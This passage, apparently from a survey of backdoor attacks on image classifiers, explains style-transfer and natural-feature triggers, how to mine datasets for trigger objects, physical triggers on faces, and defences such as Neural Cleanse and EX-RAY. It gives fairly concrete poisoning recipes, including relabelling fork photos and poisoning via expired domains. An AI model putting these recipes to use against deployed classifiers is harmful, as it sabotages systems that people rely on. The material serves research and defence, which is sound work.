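With the method of Gatys and colleagues, the attacker chooses one reference picture and computes each restyled image from scratch. The attacker can instead train a network to restyle images. In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2021), Cheng, Liu and colleagues trained such a network to make ordinary images look like photos taken at sunset.

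Cheng and colleagues used CycleGAN, a method that learns to convert one set of images into another without needing matching pairs, such as photographs of the same street at noon and at sunset. It trains one network to turn ordinary images into sunset images and a second to turn them back. Two more networks learn to distinguish real images in each set from converted ones, which pushes the first two to produce realistic images. An image converted to sunset and back should also closely match the original, so the first network can't simply replace it with an unrelated sunset. They trained this system on 250 sunset photographs and a tenth of the images from each class of the classifier's data.

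The trigger comes from a collection of sunset pictures, so it should capture what they have in common instead of the details of one. The attacker keeps the trained converter secret, and someone with only one converted picture doesn't have it. This attack also requires more access than the 2023 recipe. Cheng and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the training process and releases the finished model.

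They call this a feature-space attack, which they define as one where the difference between the altered and the original image is not constant. Taken literally, the definition doesn't separate styles from patches, because the difference for an opaque patch is *m* ⊙ (*δ* − *x*), which varies with the pixels that the patch covers. A better test is whether the new pixels depend on the photograph, as they do for a filter, a style or a learned conversion but not for a patch.

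When Cheng and colleagues used a basic poisoning attack with their sunset images, the classifier learned the images' purplish colour rather than the whole sunset style, so an ordinary purple filter produced the same wrong answer. They report that a more elaborate version of the attack avoided this shortcut and evaded three detectors of the time.

A network backdoored through style transfer with one of the 2023 styles may also learn to respond to colour alone, in which case the reference picture is a poor description of the trigger. A researcher could test this by recolouring ordinary photographs to match the jellybeans, without adding their texture, and counting how many the network assigns to the target class.

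### Sepia prints, wooden ladles and sunsets

If an attacker poisoned a classifier's training data with a sepia filter, a scan of an old sepia print might activate the backdoor even though nobody edited the scan. The type of trigger depends on how the attacker made the training data. The sepia look is a filter trigger if the attacker applied a filter, a natural-feature trigger if the attacker collected real sepia prints and changed only their labels, and a style trigger if the attacker used one sepia print as the reference for style transfer. The style trigger may also include the grain of the paper.

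A wrong answer on the scan would not prove the model has a backdoor. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* notes that filters change the predicted class of some images even in models that nobody attacked. The scan could also activate a backdoor planted with a different kind of trigger. If the network with the wood-grain trigger had learned to respond to the colour brown alone, it might classify a sepia photograph of a ladle as a capuchin. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) report in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* that poisoned classifiers also respond to triggers other than the attacker's, including some made from colours.

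Whether a real wooden ladle would trigger the backdoor is harder to predict. Its wood grain covers only the ladle, whereas style transfer puts grain over the whole image. ImageNet probably also includes some correctly labeled pictures of wooden ladles, which would work against the backdoor in the same way as the counterexamples an attacker adds on purpose. Casper and colleagues measured their published success rates on images they restyled themselves, so those rates don't show whether a real ladle would trigger the backdoor.

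Elephants pose the same problem for the elephant-skin trigger, which is supposed to make the network classify any image as ice cream. ImageNet contains many photographs of elephants, and all but the few that the researchers relabelled kept their correct labels. To fit both these and the poisoned pictures, the network had to use some difference between elephant skin on an elephant and elephant skin over a whole scene. That difference could be the covered background, the lack of an elephant's outline or traces of the style transfer. A close-up photograph filled with real elephant skin shares the first two features with the poisoned pictures but not the third, so it would be a good test of which ones the network had learned.

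An attacker might be able to use some style triggers without editing the image file. Gatys and colleagues transferred the look of New York at night to a daytime photograph of London. An attacker who used that style as a trigger might only need to take a photograph at night. A real sunset or a tinted piece of plastic in front of the lens might activate the backdoor of Cheng and colleagues, particularly the simple version that responds to purple. These methods would not reproduce a style that puts jellybeans on a piggy bank. For that, the attacker could restyle a photograph, print it and hold the print up to the camera, provided that printing preserves the style and the print fills the view.

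A style that occurs in nature also makes the backdoor easier to discover, because some of the user's own test photographs may activate it. If ordinary sunsets are the trigger, for example, the user may notice that the model gives the same wrong answer for photographs taken at sunset. A jellybean style is very unlikely to appear by accident, but to use it the attacker usually needs a way to submit an edited file, such as a website that classifies uploaded pictures.

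## Natural-feature triggers

A natural-feature trigger requires no image editing, either during training or when the classifier is used. The attacker finds training photographs that already contain some object, such as a fork, and changes only their labels. These photographs have no pasted border or style-transfer noise, so the only sign of the attack is the wrong label.

An attacker has less control over a natural trigger such as a fork than over a pasted-in trigger such as a particular green star. Many photographs already contain forks, and the attacker will probably miss some of them, whereas hardly any contain that star until someone adds it.

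### How a plate of pasta becomes a cicada

Casper and colleagues published four backdoors of this kind. Forks triggered the label "cicada", apples "bucket", sandwiches "cellphone" and donuts "spoonbill" (a wading bird). They found these objects with a pretrained detector, a network already trained to recognise such things in pictures.

They chose only objects that are not among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that a "fork" class would contain about a thousand photographs of forks, all labelled "fork". The attacker would have to relabel these too, which would destroy the class, or leave them with labels that conflict with the backdoor. Some overlap remains, since ImageNet has no "apple" class but does have a "Granny Smith" class.

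A detector normally gives each object it finds a confidence score, and the user chooses the minimum score that counts. Casper and colleagues adjusted this threshold for each trigger until about one image in 1,500 qualified, twice the poison rate of their patches and styles. Suppose the trigger is a fork and the training set has one million images, so the attacker wants about 670 of them. If 1,200 images score above 0.5 and 670 score above 0.8, the threshold has to be 0.8. The 530 images that score between 0.5 and 0.8 keep their correct labels. Some of them may show a rake or a comb, but any that do show forks work against the backdoor in the same way as cover samples. A lower threshold would relabel more images with forks, but also more without them.

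For example, a photograph from ImageNet's carbonara class might show a fork on the rim of the plate. The detector finds the fork with a score of 0.93, and the attacker's program changes the label from "carbonara" to "cicada".

Fine-tuning starts from a network that already recognises pasta. For this photograph, it might give "carbonara" a probability of 0.9 and "cicada" 0.001. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labelled class, so it would be −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, with the original label, but is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9, with the new one. The photograph therefore has an unusually large effect on the next parameter update.

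That adjustment makes "cicada" more likely for anything with the features in the picture, including the pasta and the plate as well as the fork. Ordinary photographs of carbonara then train the network to associate pasta with its own class again. Training weakens the link between forks and "cicada" less, because forks have no class of their own and most of those that the detector found are now labelled "cicada". Over the two epochs, the network sees this photograph twice, along with several hundred other relabelled ones. The backdoor works if the network then classifies a new photograph with a fork in it, such as one of a salad, as a cicada. For all four objects, this happened in fewer than half of the tests, much less often than with patches or styles.

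Casper and colleagues suggest that these may be the most realistic of their backdoors, since any network trained on ImageNet learns to associate forks with food in much the same way. (Whether a rule of this kind should count as a backdoor at all is a separate question.)

Someone who buys expired web domains could create the same poisoned example without access to the labels, by serving an unedited photograph of a fork with the caption "cicada".

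### Mining a dataset for triggers

Casper and colleagues based their method on *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022), which first circulated as *Natural Backdoor Datasets*. That paper was meant to save researchers from having to photograph real objects in order to study them as triggers. One set of about 3,000 pictures of ten people had taken months to make. Existing datasets already contain suitable photographs, such as tables with pencils on them. If someone relabels these from "table" to "chair", the pencil becomes a trigger.

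A useful trigger has to appear in images with many other classes, and often enough with each. To find such objects, Wenger and colleagues turned each dataset into a graph. Each class is a point, and a line joins two classes that appear together, weighted by the number of images containing both. Building the graph requires a list of all the objects in each image. Open Images, a large public dataset, comes with human-checked lists. ImageNet normally has only one label per image, so the researchers generated the others with software.

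They then looked for the most central points, using four standard measures from network analysis. The simplest, degree, counts the other classes an object appears with. Weighted degree adds up the images in which they appear together. Betweenness, which measures how often a point lies on the shortest routes between other points, gave the most consistent results.

The next step is to choose which classes to poison. Suppose that jeans appear with guitars in 150 images, with motorcycles in 110 and with helmets in 90, and that motorcycles and helmets appear together in 60. If the attacker relabels the images with jeans from all three classes, many of them will also show both a motorcycle and a helmet, and the network may come to associate the helmet with the target class. The method therefore looks for the largest group of classes that don't overlap with one another, ignoring any overlap of fewer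 than 15 images. Here it would keep guitars and either motorcycles or helmets. (Finding the largest group exactly takes too long on a big graph, so the researchers used an approximation.)

Wenger and colleagues kept only triggers that had at least five such classes, each with 200 images without the trigger and 50 with it. They also dropped people and body parts, which would get into photographs by accident and set off the backdoor. The remaining triggers included jeans, chain-link fences and doormats in ImageNet, and wheels, jeans and chairs in Open Images. The fences appeared with tigers, cougars and red wolves, presumably in zoos, and the doormats with loafers and several breeds of dog. Jeans are an odd trigger to keep after filtering out accidental ones, since they are in so many photographs of people. The researchers acknowledge that what makes a trigger viable is subjective and depends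 on the situation.

In most experiments, they extracted ten classes with at least 250 clean images each from a larger dataset and used them to retrain the last layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet, with a poison rate of 20%. For three triggers from Open Images, the average attack success rate was 68%. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% for networks without a backdoor. When they skipped the step that removes overlapping classes, the attack success rate fell to 63% and clean accuracy to 58%, so the step mainly protects clean accuracy.

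Results also varied with the type of network. With jeans as the trigger, they were:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77% | 75% |
| DenseNet | 74% | 67% |
| VGG16 | 69% | 69% |
| Inception | 70% | 61% |

A poison rate of 20% is 300 times the one in 1,500 that Casper and colleagues used, mostly because the datasets differ in size. With 2,500 clean images, a 20% rate means 625 poisoned ones, and one in 1,500 would give about 670 in a set of a million. The two groups therefore used similar numbers of relabelled photographs for each trigger. In the smaller set, these were mixed with far fewer ordinary photographs, and the network had to tell apart only ten classes.

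### Sunglasses, tape and earrings

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passananti and colleagues, 2020) used photographs that took months to make. Ten volunteers posed with and without seven trigger objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The researchers took 535 pictures without a trigger and 2,670 with one, indoors and outdoors, all on the same model of phone.

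The classifier's task was to name the person. The researchers took three networks pretrained on faces and retrained their last layers on the new pictures. For the main results, a quarter of the training images showed the trigger, and all of these had the same volunteer's name as their label. The researchers repeated the attack with each of the ten volunteers as the target, and the average attack success rates were:

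| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Either tattoo | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

The comparison figure for networks without a backdoor was about 10%, as expected if one test image in ten showed the target anyway. Only the earrings failed consistently. Even when they reached 85% with DenseNet, clean accuracy fell to 63%.

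Wenger and colleagues thought the earrings worked less well because of their position. Size doesn't explain the difference, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well. Using a saliency method, the researchers found that the networks relied mostly on the middle of the face, even for pictures with earrings. They then edited the images to move the objects. Earrings on the face worked 99% of the time and earrings off the face 69%. Moving the bandana off the face lowered its rate from 98% to 72%, and moving the sunglasses lowered theirs from 99% to 81%. A network trained to recognise faces relies little on what surrounds them, so a trigger there has less effect.

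Most objects still worked as triggers when the attacker controlled only part of the training data. In another experiment, the researchers combined pictures of their ten volunteers with pictures of 65 public figures. The attacker could supply only the volunteers' pictures, poisoned a quarter of those pictures, and chose one of the public figures as the target. The tape's success rate fell to 68%, but the other five objects, excluding the earrings, worked at least 85% of the time. Sunglasses and bandanas also remained effective when the test photographs were blurred, noisy or heavily compressed.

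The attacker doesn't need to photograph anyone wearing the object. When the researchers edited sunglasses or a bandana into the training pictures, the real objects set off the backdoor about as often as the edited ones did. The sunglasses are then a patch trigger by the test applied earlier to the Post-it note, because the attacker pasted them into the training data. This result is also much stronger evidence that a pasted trigger can carry over to a real object than the single photograph of the stop sign.

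### Placed objects and found objects

Whether the trigger is a volunteer's sunglasses or a fork in an old photograph, the poisoned pictures are unedited and have wrong labels. But the face experiments provide little evidence about triggers like the fork, because the volunteers put on the sunglasses to create a trigger, while the fork was already in the photograph.

Someone who places a trigger object in a scene can use the same one every time and make sure that it is visible. Objects that already appear in a dataset's photos are less consistent. A fork, for example, may be silver or plastic, and it may be half hidden by food or cut off by the frame. Wenger and colleagues' method for mining datasets assumes that all examples of an object look fairly alike, and they consider that their results support this. The assumption is probably safer for chain-link fences than for chairs.

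The volunteers posed in many settings both with and without the objects, so the background did not predict the label. In found photographs, however, forks usually appear with plates, tables and food, so a network trained on the relabelled images could learn to associate a table laid for a meal with the label "cicada". Correctly labelled pictures of food limit this but probably don't prevent it entirely. As a result, a fork on a lawn might not trigger the backdoor, and a plate of soup with a spoon might.

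The closest thing to a direct comparison is a smaller experiment in the face study, in which the researchers put a yellow smiley sticker on objects from nine classes. The later paper on mining datasets reports an attack success rate of 84% for this backdoor at a poison rate of 20%, against 68% for the found objects. (The original paper reports over 90% for the sticker once the poison rate reaches 10%.) But the classes with the sticker were household objects and probably easier to recognise, since clean accuracy was also higher (89% against 72%), so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the trigger.

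Detectors designed for pasted patterns often missed both kinds of object. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the pixels that would make the model assign any image to one class. In the face study, it flagged 60% of the models with dot stickers, the objects most like a patch, but only 10% of those with sunglasses and none with tattoos or a bandana. With found objects, it identified the target class in 16% of models. Another defence, activation clustering, relies on poisoned and clean images activating different neurons. In the face study, the neurons they activated overlapped considerably, perhaps because real objects resemble things that the network already represents. SentiNet, which uses a saliency method to look for the object itself, did better, flagging about 57% of the poisoned images with found objects.

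Defenders have one advantage when the trigger is a worn object, because people can list many of the likely ones. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025; first presented in 2021) presents a method for finding triggers such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The true trigger was among the method's top five guesses 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search.

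### Semantic triggers

Many papers use the term "semantic trigger", but not always in the same sense. Abbasi and colleagues define semantic triggers as naturally occurring attributes, such as the colour of someone's clothes or an object in the background. Yet their survey discusses the worn objects and the mined datasets under patch triggers, and eyeglass frames under both patch and semantic triggers. That grouping makes sense for classifying triggers by whether they cover a small area. It is less useful for working out what an attacker has to do, since a patch attack edits the training images and relabelling does not.

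Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, use a broader definition. Their attacker adds a set *B* of unedited images to the training set *D* and gives them all the label *t*:

*D_p* = *D* ∪ *B*

The images in *B* can show anything and need not share an object. The attacker does best to choose images unlike those in *D*, because otherwise the backdoor interferes with the model's ordinary task. Images of forks found inside ImageNet don't meet this condition, since a relabelled plate of carbonara looks like the correctly labelled ones. This kind of conflict may be one reason why clean accuracy fell by seven percentage points in the experiments with mined datasets.

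Berta and colleagues also argue that an attacker could hardly plant such a backdoor by only publishing poisoned data, because the added images are unrelated to the rest of the dataset. They therefore assume that the attacker is the company that trains the model. Their argument doesn't apply to found objects, which are already in the dataset, so someone who only assigns labels might be able to plant the backdoor.

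Berta and colleagues list earlier examples of natural-feature triggers, including green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of a wall with vertical stripes. If an attacker relabels green cars but not green frogs, the trigger is class-conditional. Berta and colleagues also mention composite backdoors, which activate only when two objects appear together.

Recent work has extended these ideas from classifiers to object detectors, which also locate objects. *CIS-BA* (2025) points out that digital triggers are less useful in the real world because the attacker has to edit the image. It also describes earlier attacks on detectors that used T-shirts, combinations of objects or the angle of an object as triggers. Angles suit only a few classes, since most objects rarely appear tilted. *DETOUR* (2026) uses ordinary objects that fit the scene as triggers. It found that a trigger learned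 at one position in the image also worked at nearby positions, and that training with several positions, sizes and fields of view let it work anywhere in the image. Random placement probably has a similar effect for the 2023 patches.

*ConSeg* (2025) studies image segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. It attributes the low success rates of earlier natural triggers to their weaker signal and tries to raise those rates with triggers that suit their surroundings. This fits the pattern in the 2023 network, although segmentation is a different task and the weaker signal is only a proposed explanation.

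### One apple, three triggers

In the 2023 network, an apple in a photograph was supposed to produce the label "bucket". An attacker who wanted that result could use the apple in three ways:

| Form of the apple | Kind of trigger | What the attacker must control in training | What the attacker must control in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picture of an apple pasted into a photograph | Patch | The pixels and labels of some examples | The image file, or a sticker or real apple in front of the camera if the backdoor carries over |
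| A whole photograph with the texture of apple skin | Style | The pixels and labels of some examples | The image file |
| A photograph that contains an apple | Natural feature | Only the labels, and a way to find the apples | The choice of photograph, or an apple in front of the camera |

As with the Post-it note, the kind of trigger depends on the training data. If the attacker pasted images of apples into the training photographs, the trigger is a patch, even when a real apple sets it off. If the attacker instead photographed real apples next to chairs and lamps, without editing any pixels, the trigger is a natural feature. The second attacker has to control the scene as well as the label, but can use the same apple in every photograph.

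Apple skin that fills the frame in a close-up is also a natural-feature trigger if the attacker only relabels the photo. To make a style trigger, the attacker has to use the close-up as the reference for style transfer, so that a chair in another photo takes on the same red and yellow streaks.

The natural apple is the easiest trigger to supply but the hardest to restrict to the attacker, because anyone can put an apple in front of a camera without knowing about the backdoor. *FIGhost* (2025), which proposes fluorescent ink as a trigger on traffic signs, identifies a related problem with physical objects in general. An object left in place affects every target until someone removes it, which limits the attacker's control over timing and increases the risk of getting caught.

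Apples will also appear in the user's test photographs. If they are as common there as in the relabelled training data, a test set of 50,000 images contains about 33 of them. Even if the network classified all of them as buckets, overall accuracy would fall by less than 0.1 percentage points, which nobody would notice. But a test set of that size with 1,000 equally sized classes has only 50 images of buckets, so a user who checked every image classified as a bucket could find up to 33 pictures of apples.

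## Backdoor or ordinary learned feature

The 2023 network learned to link forks with cicadas in much the same way as it learned to link them with food, but Casper and colleagues call only the cicada link a trojan. Several criteria could justify this distinction, though each misclassifies some cases.

### Intent, labels, strength and harm

The attacker's intent is an obvious criterion, but inspecting the network can't reveal it. Someone relabelled the photographs of forks on purpose, while nobody set out to link forks with food. If a bug in a company's labelling software had given the same 670 or so photographs the label "cicada", the training data would be identical, and the same training run would produce the same network. Intent is still a good reason to distrust whoever supplied the data, and Reese and colleagues think the choice of word should depend on it. In their analysis of image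 classifiers that nobody attacked, they use the term "natural vulnerabilities" rather than "natural trojans", because "trojan" implies that someone meant to manipulate the model.

Another possible criterion is that a backdoor is learned from false labels, such as "cicada" for a photo of a plate of carbonara. This fits all the 2023 backdoors but misses clean-label attacks, in which every label is correct. It is also too broad, because honest labelling mistakes are false labels too, and a few scattered ones don't teach the network any rule.

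Casper and colleagues write that trojans tend to be particularly strongly learned associations. That is true of their patches and styles, but their four natural objects worked less than half the time, and some ordinary features do better. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, describe a 25 × 25 pixel patch that resembles the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird. When they put it in the corner of hummingbird photographs, an ordinary ImageNet model they had downloaded classified 78% of them as juncos. The patch had to work on only one class, which is easier than working on all of them. Still, a test based on strength would count the junco patch as a backdoor and miss the fork, one of the natural objects.

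Harm doesn't distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary learned feature either, because the amount of harm depends on what people use the classifier for. The link between forks and food usually helps the network, but it can cause mistakes, for instance when a fork lies in a toolbox. The link between forks and cicadas may do no harm in an app that sorts holiday photos.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) suggests another criterion, which is whether exploiting the behavior requires a secret key. Its backdoors work only for someone who knows the key, whereas anyone could exploit a weakness that arises naturally. This criterion clearly distinguishes backdoors built around a key, but not those triggered by a fork or a smiley emoji, because anyone can use a fork and anyone who guesses the emoji can use it.

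### The indistinguishability argument

Intent and secrecy are facts about people, so one might hope that the training data at least shows which features someone planted. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that it doesn't, unless one makes assumptions about what clean data looks like. Their argument has five steps, the last of them largely implicit:

1. Statisticians have methods for learning from partly corrupted data. In the standard setting, most examples come from a known distribution and an adversary chooses the rest. The guarantees depend on the structure of that distribution, for instance on extreme values being rare.
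2. Nobody has a comparable description of natural images.
3. An attacker can choose a trigger that already occurs in ordinary photographs. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels correct. The trained network then leaned towards "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else.
4. Clean datasets contain features that work as triggers without any attack. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can produce the answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture makes "deer" more likely.
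5. The same training set could therefore come from an attacker or from ordinary photography. A method that examines only the training set has to give the same verdict in both cases.

They conclude that every defence relies on some assumption, stated or not, about the clean data or the attack. They identify four in existing defences, and each can fail. Some defences assume that poisoned and clean examples produce separate patterns of activity inside the network, but an attacker who knows this can prevent it. Some assume that the trigger changes the image only slightly, but a trigger such as a hat can change much of it. Some assume that poisoned examples don't help the network to classify clean ones, but in a clean-label attack they may. Others assume that a network can do well using only features that appear in more examples than the attacker can poison, but real datasets contain many useful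 rare features.

The argument holds for a method that has no information about what the pictures show. A person can see that carbonara labelled "cicada" is mislabelled because they already know what carbonara looks like. Backdoors can therefore be detected in practice, but only with information from outside the dataset. The hats are harder to detect this way than the forks because their labels are correct, so a reviewer could notice only that an unusual number of cats wear hats.

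With information from outside the training set, a defender can also better explain how the two fork rules differ, because forks really do occur with food but not with cicadas. This test requires trustworthy outside examples. It is also hard to apply to antlers, which really do occur with deer but which an attacker can still use to make the network misclassify a frog.

### Looking for the strongest feature

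Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose one that they tie to the success of the attack: the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature *φ* as a function that gives 1 for every image that contains a certain thing, such as a red square or a cat's ears, and 0 for every other image. Its strength is the effect of adding one more example with that feature to the training set:

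*s_φ*(*k*) = *g_φ*(*k* + 1) − *g_φ*(*k*)

Here *g_φ*(*k*) is the average output of models trained on random subsets of the data that contain exactly *k* examples with the feature. The output is the margin by which a model scores the dataset's label above the alternatives on other examples with the feature. For a poisoned example, that label is the target class. To illustrate with probabilities instead of margins, suppose models trained on 100 triggered pictures assign the target class to another triggered picture with probability 0.300, and models trained on 101 do so with probability 0.304. The strength at *k* = 100 is then 0.004.

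If the trigger *b* appears in *p* training examples, the assumption is

*s_b*(*a* · *p*) ≥ *s_φ*(*a* · *p*) + *d*

for every other feature *φ* that also appears in *p* examples. The number *a* is the share of the training data in each random subset, and *d* is some positive margin.

Khaddaj and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that an effective backdoor raises the output from low, with no poisoned examples, to high, with all *p* of them, so its strength must be large somewhere in between. But the assumption requires the strength to be large at one particular point, and larger there than that of any other feature.

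To find the trigger without knowing it in advance, the defense estimates how much each training picture affects the model's output on each of the others. Poisoned pictures strongly support one another because training on one helps the model learn the rule that the others follow. The defense searches for groups of pictures with strong mutual support and scores each picture by how often it appears in them. It then deletes the highest-scoring pictures, usually 10% of the training set, and trains a new model on the rest.

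They tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, four with changed labels and four with clean labels. For each attack they trained 100,000 small networks, typically on random halves of the data. In seven of the eight, a random poisoned picture had a higher estimated strength than a random clean one at least 97% of the time. In the other, this happened 61% of the time. That attack had so many poisoned pictures that half of them were enough to teach the rule completely, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. When the networks were trained on 30% of the data instead of half, the figure rose from 61% to 99%.

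The defence also worked. Without it, the models classified between 11% and 76% of triggered images correctly, depending on the attack. After the deletion and retraining, they classified 83–85% correctly, and clean accuracy fell by about two to three percentage points. An older defence, based on the assumption that poisoned examples don't help with clean ones, did slightly better on six of the attacks, slightly worse on a seventh and much worse on the eighth (71% against 85%).

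None of the eight attacks used a natural-feature trigger, and the assumption seems a poor fit for the forks. Suppose an object appears in 670 relabelled pictures and raises the share of new pictures classified as the target class from 0 to 50%, more than any of the four natural objects achieved. Its average strength is 0.5/670, or about 0.0007 per picture. If the distinctive look of a dog breed also appears in 670 pictures and lets the network recognise 75% of new ones, its average strength is 0.75/670, or about 0.0011. The fork pictures that kept their correct labels would weaken the trigger further. The four objects also have about the same number of relabelled pictures, so at most one of them can be the strongest feature of that size.

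Khaddaj and colleagues reply to cases like this that if another feature is stronger, an attacker could use it to greater effect, so a defence has no reason to pick out the planted one. This makes sense for someone who wants to know the network's weaknesses. But the defence they propose deletes the pictures it flags, and here it might delete photographs of a dog breed and leave the forks.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

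Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, take the reply further and leave the attacker out of the definition. They say a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and someone can find a single transformation that makes it assign most inputs to one wrong class without changing what a person would see in them. They compare this to software, where a flaw counts as a security hole whether a programmer left it by mistake or on purpose.

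When such a weakness exists in a model that nobody attacked, it is a naturally arising backdoor. "Natural" here describes the history of the model, and the trigger itself can be entirely artificial. Tao and colleagues computed theirs by searching for a transformation *T* that minimises

E[ *L*( *f*(*T*(*x*)), *y_t* ) ] + *λ* · *R*(*T*)

The first term is the average loss when the target class *y_t* is treated as the correct answer, so it is small when *T* causes the classifier to assign images to that class. The second term is a penalty that rises steeply as the change to the image approaches a set limit. The researchers accepted a trigger only if it changed the image no more than the corresponding planted attack did.

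They searched 56 models from the internet: 40 image classifiers, 14 language models and two models for analysing software. Every model had at least one naturally arising backdoor, and they found 315 in total. Existing detectors found at most 65, all of them patches. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, less than 1% of the image, sent 94% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. For 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers, the average success rates of the best triggers found were:

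| Type of change | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Half the picture replaced with one from another class | 100% |
| Style change, comparable to the sunset attack | 90% |
| Patch | 88% |
| Photo filter | 68% |
| Small warp, comparable to *WaNet* | 32% |

The top row shows that the limit matters a lot. A person would also hesitate over a picture that is half cat and half aeroplane, so it is doubtful whether such a picture meets the researchers' condition about human perception. The small patch on ImageNet is much better evidence.

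Tao and colleagues think the datasets are the main cause. They computed triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most worked more than 70% of the time, which suggests the models had learned the same superficial features from the same pictures.

TrojAI's test team treated a clean model as possibly having a weakness if at least half of the competing teams' best detectors misclassified it. Over twelve rounds, which included text models as well as image models, the team found 126 such candidates among 1,730 clean models. The candidates tended to have undergone stronger adversarial training (training on inputs altered to mislead the model). But this selection shows only that detectors struggled with these models, and Reese and colleagues say further work is needed to establish whether they had any real weakness.

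In a separate experiment, the team computed patches for clean and poisoned traffic-sign classifiers. Large patches worked on nearly all of them, probably because a patch that covers most of a sign acts as a new sign. Small patches were the relevant test because they covered 5–15% of the sign, about as much as the planted polygons. Some of them reproduced a planted trigger. Excluding those, clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable, and no small patch worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers worked almost every time. Plain black or random patches did worse than computed ones, so covering part of the sign doesn't by itself explain the effect.

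Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. The contrast with Tao and colleagues may arise partly because many of the traffic-sign classifiers had adversarial training, and partly because the team also altered the images with effects such as rain and fog. Only one of the 108 clean models in that round was a candidate, so the experiment can't show whether the models that detectors often misjudged were unusually vulnerable.

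Computed patches are still rather unlike forks. A closer parallel is Reese and colleagues' example of a network that identifies buildings in aerial images. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases rarely do, so the network may learn to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. An army that knew this could build one to disguise a base. To look for such features, the team compared a network's error rates within one true class *y*, with and without some attribute *Z*:

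Pr[error | *Z* = 1, *Y* = *y*] − Pr[error | *Z* = 0, *Y* = *y*]

On a large set of satellite images, the error rate for military facilities differed significantly between pictures taken from 8 to 9 a.m. and those taken at other times. The team tried many time windows and reported the one with the largest effect, so the result is exploratory. The error rate also includes errors of any kind, whereas a backdoor leads to one particular wrong answer.

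### Telling planted triggers from natural ones

Liu and colleagues try to separate backdoors from ordinary learned features by checking whether a trigger consists of features that already distinguish the target class. In one example, a clean TrojAI model had to tell apart two blue octagonal signs with different small symbols at the centre. The detector ABS found a patch that made the model mistake one sign for the other, and reported the model as poisoned. The patch looked like the other sign's symbol.

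EX-RAY starts from such a patch and a few clean pictures of both classes. In one layer of the network, it looks for the smallest set of channels whose values it can swap between pictures of the two classes so that the network's answers swap as well. These channels represent the difference between the classes. It then repeats the search for pictures of the source class with and without the patch, to find the channels that represent the patch. Each search gives a list, *M*₁ and *M*₂, with a number from 0 (no swap) to 1 (full swap) for each channel. The patch counts as natural if the lists overlap enough:

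Σ min(*M*₁, *M*₂) > *c* · min(Σ *M*₁, Σ *M*₂)

For example, with five channels, *M*₁ could be (1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0) and *M*₂ could be (1, 0.8, 0, 0, 0.2). The overlap is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the smaller total is 2.0. With a threshold *c* of 0.8, the patch is natural because the overlap is more than 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6.

In one test, 276 models had polygon triggers and 552 were clean. ABS alone caught 254 of the poisoned models but also flagged 218 clean ones. Adding EX-RAY reduced the false positives to 19, but also reduced the correct detections to 198. Across all the TrojAI and ImageNet tests, EX-RAY removed 78–100% of the false positives and lost up to 30% of the correct detections.

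This doesn't refute the indistinguishability argument, because EX-RAY needs clean pictures of every class and relies on the attacker choosing a trigger that is foreign to the target class. Forks are foreign to cicadas, so EX-RAY should identify the fork trigger as planted if another tool can first reconstruct it. An attacker who used antlers as a trigger for "deer" would probably avoid detection.

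Liu and colleagues give practical reasons for distinguishing planted backdoors from natural triggers. They think it is unfair to blame a model's creators for natural triggers that similar classes make inevitable. A user can keep a model with such triggers and treat its answers with care, but should reject a sabotaged one. Planted backdoors are also easier to remove than confusion between two similar birds.

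Tao and colleagues reply that an attacker can exploit both kinds equally well, so a defender should look for both. This is persuasive when the attacker has a copy of the model and some sample images, which their method requires. In that case, poisoning the data may be unnecessary. They also show that retraining can repair some naturally arising backdoors. When they retrained a CIFAR-10 model on pictures with computed patches, the success rate of such patches fell from 95% to 27%, and clean accuracy fell by two percentage points. Attacks that replaced half the picture still succeeded every time.

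### What counts as a false alarm

In the usual scoring, a detector raises a false alarm when it flags a model that nobody poisoned. The number of false alarms depends heavily on the detector's settings. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models in one round of TrojAI. Reese and colleagues counted only two candidates among 72 clean test models from the same round, but they counted a model only if at least half of the teams' best detectors were wrong about it.

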